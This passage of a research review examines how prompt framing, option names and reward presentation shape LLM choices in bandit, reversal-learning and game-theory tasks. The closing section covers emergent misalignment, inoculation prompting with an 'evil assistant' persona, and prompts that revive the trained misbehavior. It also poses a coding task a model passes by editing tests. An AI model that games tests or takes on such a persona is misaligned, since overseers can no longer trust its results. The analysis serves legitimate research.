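The researchers measured regret as the points a player loses by not always choosing the best option, divided by the most it could lose. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best option, and 1 means always choosing the worst. Over ten rounds, a player who tries each option once and then stays with the best has a regret of (0 + 25 + 50)/(10 × 50) = 0.15. UCB also scored 0.15 in this task.

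| Model | Setting | Random names | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Bandit | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 32B | Farm | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 32B | Clothing | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Bandit | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Farm | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Clothing | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Bandit | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
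| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Farm | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Clothing | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

OLMo's regret of 1.00 means it chose the worst option almost every time. It picked "Highest", received 25 points, and never learned that another option gave 75. A Q-learner that stops exploring can also get stuck on a bad option.

The setting affected OLMo's performance even when the names were random. Its regret was 0.29 when the prompt called the task a bandit problem and 0.47 in the farm setting. A player who picked one option at random and never switched would average 0.5, so OLMo seems to have explored very little in the farm setting. Qwen3 and Gemini showed no such difference. OLMo's difference is tentative because each condition had only ten runs, but the effect of misleading names on Qwen3 and OLMo is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

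Trusting an option's name can be sensible. When the names were helpful, Qwen3 and OLMo beat UCB because they didn't spend rounds on worse options. With these payoffs, a model that tries both other options loses 75 points if the names are accurate and gains 425 points over ten rounds if they are misleading. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the chance of misleading names exceeds 15%. Over 100 rounds, the threshold falls to 1.5%, so never checking is much harder to justify in a long task.

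Gemini was less sensitive to ranks. In the clothing setting, however, some names required general knowledge to judge, such as which garment suits a climate, and Gemini's regret rose to 0.56 when these names were misleading. Austin and colleagues suggest that Gemini relies more on associations with names when a task is harder. That is plausible, but the clothing task also supplied information about the user and the climate, which made it more reasonable to rely on the names.

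A warning that names might be misleading increased exploration slightly, and adding "Make sure to explore" increased it much more. Both usually reduced regret with misleading names and raised it with helpful ones, as one would expect if the model tried more options. Because the instruction changes how the model approaches the task, the lower regret with misleading names doesn't show that the rewards alone were enough to counter the names' influence.

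### How the rewards are presented

Subtracting 100 from every payoff keeps the same best option and the same differences between options, but it changes the payoffs themselves, so it isn't an equivalent framing. When Austin and colleagues made this change, the models generally explored more. In a separate test, the researchers fixed the first reward at values from −2 to 2. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to try another option after a negative reward, but the size of the reward had no clear effect.

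The researchers attribute this to expectations about normal reward values that the models learned from text. But a simple Q-learner could behave the same way without reading any text. If its estimates all start at zero and it always picks the option with the highest estimate, it will repeat its first choice after a reward of 25 but switch to an untried option after a reward of −75. The models behaved as if they expected an untried option to give a reward of about zero, and that expectation may or may not come from the text they learned from.

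A reward's influence also depends on how the prompt describes it. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested a neutral list of outcomes against one that also compared the outcomes with each other. The comparisons added no new information, since both lists showed the outcome of every available option in each round. Four models, including GPT-4, completed a total of 1,200 runs across five bandit tasks, in which the options were slot machines.

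During the learning phase, each machine always appeared with the same other machine or machines. A test then paired it with every other machine, without showing any further rewards. The comparisons raised the share of correct choices in the learning phase from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it in the test from 77.1% to 73.4%. They seem to have helped the models learn which machine was better in each original pairing, but made them worse at learning how much reward it gave.

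To describe this bias, Hayes and colleagues fitted a learner that gives each outcome the value

v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value.

The absolute value scales a reward to between 0 and 1 using the range of all rewards so far, while the relative value compares it only with the outcomes available in that round. The weight ω sets how much the relative value counts.

Suppose rewards have ranged from $10 to $40. Machine A pays $20 next to a machine that pays $15, and machine B pays $25 next to one that pays $30. Their absolute values are 0.33 and 0.5, but their relative values are 1 and 0. With ω at 0.5, A gets a value of 0.67 and B gets 0.25, so the learner prefers the machine that pays less. It makes this mistake whenever ω is above 1/7.

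In one of the five tasks, a perfect player would choose the machine with the higher relative value in 62.5% of test choices. The models did so in 72% with the neutral list and 93% with the comparisons. A description that helps a model learn one set of choices can therefore make the model worse at the next set, even when the description adds no information and the rewards stay the same.

### When new rewards contradict old ones

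A model that has settled on an option must also respond when that option's rewards get worse. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) asked models to play a space explorer choosing between two planets. Each choice won or lost 100 gold coins, and the better planet changed several times over 250 rounds. The prompt included a warning that this could happen.

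When the changes followed a random order, people switched planets after about 50% of losses. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash switched after 21%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 after 4%. After the better planet changed, DeepSeek kept choosing the old one for an average of 27 rounds, compared with 10 or 11 for the other two models and 3 for people.

Staying after a loss is often reasonable, because even choosing the better planet led to a loss 20% of the time. Gemini won about as many rounds as people did. DeepSeek's long delays are harder to justify. A model that responds this slowly to losses might also take a long time to stop choosing an option that a story had made attractive.

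The researchers changed the planets' letters and their order and found similar learning, so those details don't explain the result. They kept the space story throughout, so a test of narrative framing would need to repeat the task with another story and count each model's losses before it switches.

### Training a model to explore

Training might prevent some of these failures by teaching models to try more options. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 tried, on average, only 65% of the options in a ten-option task, even when they reasoned first. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning made the models explore more, though still less than they should. Such training could weaken the effect of a misleading name by letting the model see more of the actual rewards.

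In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two smaller Qwen 2.5 models on bandit tasks. The models' skill carried over to tasks six times as long and to rewards with a different distribution. But the trained models were also more likely than the original ones to stop exploring too soon, and their good average results partly hid this. A model that stops exploring too soon could fail to correct a false impression it got from an option's name.

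Schmied and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from its starting policy, and this penalty can preserve a frame's influence (see "When learning from reward should remove the effect of a frame"). Chen and colleagues left the penalty out. Their transfer tests changed the rewards and the task's length but kept the plain bandit wording, so they don't show whether the skill would carry over to a new description of the task.

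### The same task in a new wording

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, tested new wordings directly. They trained language models to navigate a grid and do simulated household tasks. Each prompt gave the goal, the possible actions, and what the agent could see and was carrying.

Aissi and colleagues used four versions of a prompt that contained the same information. One separated the items with line breaks, another changed their order, a third put them between tags, and a fourth used ordinary sentences. They assume that the best policy earns the same reward under each version. They call it prompt overfitting when a trained model earns significantly less under one version than under the version it trained on.

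In the household tasks, training on the first wording alone raised the success rate for that wording from at most 45% to over 90% for two Flan-T5 models, and from at most 20% to 85% for GPT-Neo. Success fell markedly when the wording changed. Aissi and colleagues conclude that training changed the models superficially and did not give them general knowledge of the task.

A trained model can do worse under a new wording than under the old one even if training improved its performance under both. If its success rate rises from 40% to 90% under the old wording and from 40% to 60% under the new one, training has created a 30-point gap. The untrained model's performance under each wording is therefore an essential baseline. Before training, the larger Flan-T5 model performed fairly consistently across the four versions, which suggests that training can create a sensitivity to wording as well as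 reveal one.

One remedy is to train on all four versions. Another, contrastive learning, rewards the model with the first version only but also trains it to represent the same situation similarly in every version. It adds a penalty of

max(D_same − D_different + 1, 0).

D_same is the squared distance between the model's internal representations of one situation in two wordings, and D_different is the squared distance between its representations of two different situations in the same wording. If D_same is 3 and D_different is 2, the penalty is 2. If training reduces D_same to 0.5, the penalty falls to zero. The model's representations then depend more on what is happening in a situation than on how the prompt is laid out.

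Aissi and colleagues report that this method significantly improved success with new wordings. They tested it on a fifth version of the prompt with different headings, a new order and an extra tag. The contrastive penalty had used only the other four versions, so the improvement goes beyond memorizing a list of prompts. However, the fifth version changes the format, which is a much smaller change than setting the task in a Greek labyrinth or a hospital ward.

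If the method were extended to stories and one story contained a real clue that the other lacked, training the model to represent both the same way would teach it to ignore the clue. The models were also small, with 78 million to 7 billion parameters, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Teaching a model to value payoffs

Developers can show a model the choices that a chosen payoff rule recommends, instead of letting it discover rewards by acting. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o this way, one to maximize its own payoff and the other to balance that payoff against a moral principle. Each version learned from 400 worked examples with different payoffs. This is supervised learning from calculated answers, so the model itself receives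 no rewards.

The moral version follows

U = (1 − κ) × payoff against the expected partner + κ × payoff against a copy of itself,

with κ set to 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player who cooperates with a copy of itself gets 3 points, and one who defects gets 1. If the actual partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating has a value of 1.5 + 1.5p and defecting has a value of 1 + 2p. The moral player therefore prefers to cooperate unless it is certain that the partner will cooperate, in which case the two are equal.

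The examples used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. The table gives average cooperation across six sets of payoffs.

| Player | Moving first | After the other cooperates | After the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o trained on its own payoff | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o trained on the moral rule | 98% | 89% | 6% |

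When the prompt described the desired preferences, GPT-4o remained highly cooperative and unresponsive to the payoffs. Fine-tuning clearly had an effect that the prompt did not, but it is less clear what the model learned. In this game, a self-interested player moving second always gets a higher payoff by defecting. The correct second move was therefore the same in all 400 examples, so the model could have learned it without using the payoffs.

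The first move is a better test because the right answer depends on the numbers. In one set of payoffs, each player gets 45 points if both cooperate and 15 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 10. The self-interested version estimated that a partner would cooperate half the time after cooperation and 47% of the time after defection. On those estimates, cooperating earns an average of 27.5 points and defecting about 50, yet the model cooperated in every session. Lu and colleagues suggest that cooperation was the best first move in too many of the training examples.

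The training also carried over poorly to an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of points and the other accepts or refuses. Under the most unequal offer, the second player gets 15 points for accepting and 10 for refusing, so accepting maximizes its payoff. The original GPT-4o accepted in 54% of sessions, but the version fine-tuned on its own payoff never accepted.

### Prices under two sets of instructions

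Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices in a two-seller market. The market's rules stayed the same, but one prompt emphasized long-run profit and the other emphasized exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. In a single round, independent sellers would settle on 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.93. The table shows average prices in the last 20 of 300 rounds when each model played against a copy of itself.

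| Model | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| Trained on its own payoff | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| Trained on the moral rule | 1.64 | 1.44 | 0.20 |

Both fine-tuned versions changed their prices less between prompts than the original model did. This is the study's best evidence that training on payoffs can reduce a prompt's influence in a new task, but it is weak because each average comes from only three runs. The prompts also give different strategic advice, so some change in price is reasonable.

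The price differences between prompts also reflect how each seller reacted to the other. When the two fine-tuned versions played against each other, their prices changed by only 0.17 and 0.19 between prompts, less than when either played against its own copy. Fixing the rival's prices in advance would remove this influence. Testing a version fine-tuned on 400 unrelated examples would show whether the payoffs mattered or whether any fine-tuning makes GPT-4o less responsive to these prompts.

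An even more direct test would give the fine-tuned models Ong's prisoner's dilemma with the consequences of "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. A model that had learned to compare payoffs should adjust to the swap, while one that had learned a habitual response to a familiar game might not. In the sample that Lu and colleagues print, the actions have neutral names such as "LEFT" and "SOUTH".

### A training prompt that changes what a model learns

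In the experiments above, a frame could interfere with what a model had learned. Developers can also frame the training prompts to limit what a model learns. In inoculation prompting, for example, they train the model with a prompt that openly asks for or describes an unwanted trait, then remove that prompt before using the model.

Fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws can lead to harmful behavior in unrelated conversations, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested fine-tuning on such code with a system prompt that described the model as "a malicious, evil assistant". After training, the model did not show the broader misbehavior when it had no system prompt or when the prompt described it as helpful, honest and harmless.

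A simplified calculation suggests why this might work. Suppose the model chooses between flawed and sound code, and p is the probability of flawed code. Training on a flawed example pushes the model towards flawed code in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 1% under an ordinary prompt and 90% under the malicious persona, the initial push is proportional to 0.99 under the ordinary prompt and 0.10 under the persona. The persona already makes the example likely, so training has to change the model less to fit it. This is only one possible explanation, and it doesn't show how the change spreads to other topics.

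The trait remained, however. Prompts such as "You are evil" easily brought back the misbehavior. "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree, as did "You write secure code", which asks for the opposite of what the training examples contained. The model seems to have learned to associate the trait with a range of prompts that resemble the training situation, including some that a developer might think harmless.

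This resembles prompt overfitting, except that here the dependence on the prompt is useful. A household robot should keep its skills when the wording changes, whereas inoculation prompting works only if the unwanted trait does not carry over to ordinary prompts. In both cases, testing with a single prompt gives a misleading picture of what the model has learned. The misbehavior under "You are evil" should also be compared with the original model's behavior under the same prompt, since a model can play a villain without special training.

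When a model learns from reward, the training prompt can change the examples it learns from, because the model produces them itself. Fine-tuning on fixed examples uses the same ones whatever the prompt. Suppose a coding task rewards passing tests, and the model can pass them either by solving the problem or by editing the tests. A training prompt that permits editing may lead the model to edit the tests more often, so it practices a different behavior even though the reward rule is the same.

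To separate the effect of framing from the effect of practice, an experimenter could train two models, one with a prompt that permits editing the tests and one with a prompt that forbids it, until both edit the tests equally often. Both models would then answer unrelated questions under an ordinary prompt and under each training prompt. If they still behaved differently, the amount of practice could not explain it, and the remaining explanation would be that one model learned to edit tests as a permitted action while the other learned to break a rule.
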